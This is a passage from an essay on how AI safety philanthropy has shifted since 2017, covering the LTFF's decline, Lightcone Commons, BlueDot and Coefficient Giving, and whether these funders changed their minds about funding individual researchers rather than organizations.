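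The evaluators' 2% fee may work against individuals. It doesn't depend on the number of grants, so recommending twenty researchers takes much more work than recommending two organizations for the same pay. The slow first round may also work against them. Applications closed on 23 August and recommendations were due two months later, while the LTFF's median reply in 2022 and early 2023 took 29 days. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds in 2027 and to have invited grantors give most successful applicants some of their money within two weeks.

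Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* announces that the first round is complete and links to a report on it. To judge whether the platform has replaced the LTFF, a donor could check that report for the number of individuals funded and the size of their grants. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, worries that in the longer term the evaluators' own thinking might suffer if mainstream donors start to use the platform. He was less worried because he hadn't seen this happen at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

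BlueDot has taken over much of the LTFF's work with people entering the field. In mid-2026 it planned to give about $4 million that year, and by 1 November it had given more than twice that. Its 95 career-change grants alone come to about $5.6 million, slightly more than all the grants the LTFF made in the 11 months from May 2023. These grants help people start working on AI safety but aren't designed to support someone like Wentworth through a fifth year of theoretical work. Smaller programs have also appeared, such as the $1 million round that grantmaking.ai launched in July, which offers grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for projects that would reduce existential risk from AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*.

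Beginners and people with new projects therefore have more places to apply than in 2024. Long-term support for independent researchers looks less certain. The LTFF also aimed to be a counterweight to AI companies, and this may be the hardest part of its work to replace, since it warned in 2024 that many big funders had investments in those companies or friends who ran them. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz account for about 60% of the money tentatively pledged to Lightcone's first round, and both have a lot of wealth that probably depends on AI. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the money in UK AISI's Alignment Project. A researcher who wants to criticize these companies can now apply to more funders, but many of those funders get their money from similar sources.

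### Coefficient Giving makes bigger bets

Coefficient Giving grew as the LTFF shrank. In 2025 it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, twice as much as in 2024. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has made to reduce catastrophic risks date from 2026.

A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff encourage strong grantees to ask for more money for computing and for salaries high enough to compete for top talent. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, got $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient had given it over the previous four. Staff also now see it as part of their job to help create organizations they think are missing, which is the thinking behind Project Tailwind.

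Coefficient gives two main reasons for moving faster. Its head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner because of rapid technical progress, the rise of AI agents that write code, AI companies' revenue growth and personal experience using the systems. Coefficient also expects new donors and wants organizations to be ready for them, though its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it has "basically no idea" how much money will come.

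Berger thinks Coefficient's early bets on AI safety have turned out well. A good example is Redwood, which OpenAI brought in to help analyze the attack on Hugging Face. Berger says that kind of organization wouldn't exist without philanthropy. This is some evidence that donors can build useful institutions. It would be stronger evidence on whether to fund organizations or individuals if someone looked equally carefully at the less successful organizations Coefficient funded and at the best work by people on small grants.

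### Which of these were changes of mind?

Few of the changes since 2017 were changes of mind about individual researchers. A change of mind means the funder would now treat individuals differently even if its money, its staff, the law and the other funders had stayed the same.

| Change | Main causes | A change of mind about individuals? |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF pays mostly individuals, 2019 | New managers and a large donation | No, different people were deciding |
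| LTFF turns more applicants down, 2023 | Too little money, too many applicants | No |
| LTFF funds fewer beginners, 2024 | Other programs, and the poor experience of some grantees | Partly |
| LTFF closes, 2026 | Other funders, the managers' time, legal work | No |
| TAIF emphasizes new organizations, 2026 | Expected donations | No, a new team with a different focus |
| Coefficient makes larger grants and helps start organizations, 2026 | Shorter timelines, expected donations | No, though it did change its mind about timelines |

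The 2024 change is the hardest to classify. The LTFF might well have gone back to paying beginners if MATS and BlueDot had closed the following year, which suggests that other programs were the main reason for the change. But the LTFF's comments about mentorship suggest that it would still have wanted somebody to supervise the beginners.

Legal work can only partly explain why funders now talk more about organizations, since the TAIF operates within the same charity and still accepts individuals.

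Shorter timelines don't obviously favor organizations either. An organization that starts now might spend much of the next year hiring, while a researcher with a stipend could begin next month. A funder who expects transformative AI within two years should be cautious about both new organizations and slow theoretical work. The best options are probably existing teams that can use more money immediately and individuals who already have an experiment to run.

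Expected donations better explain the interest in organizations. A funder that wants to spend ten times as much can't easily find ten times as many good individuals, or the staff to assess them. This gives a funder with $1 billion a reason to look for founders, but it gives a donor with $50,000 little reason to stop backing a good researcher she already knows.
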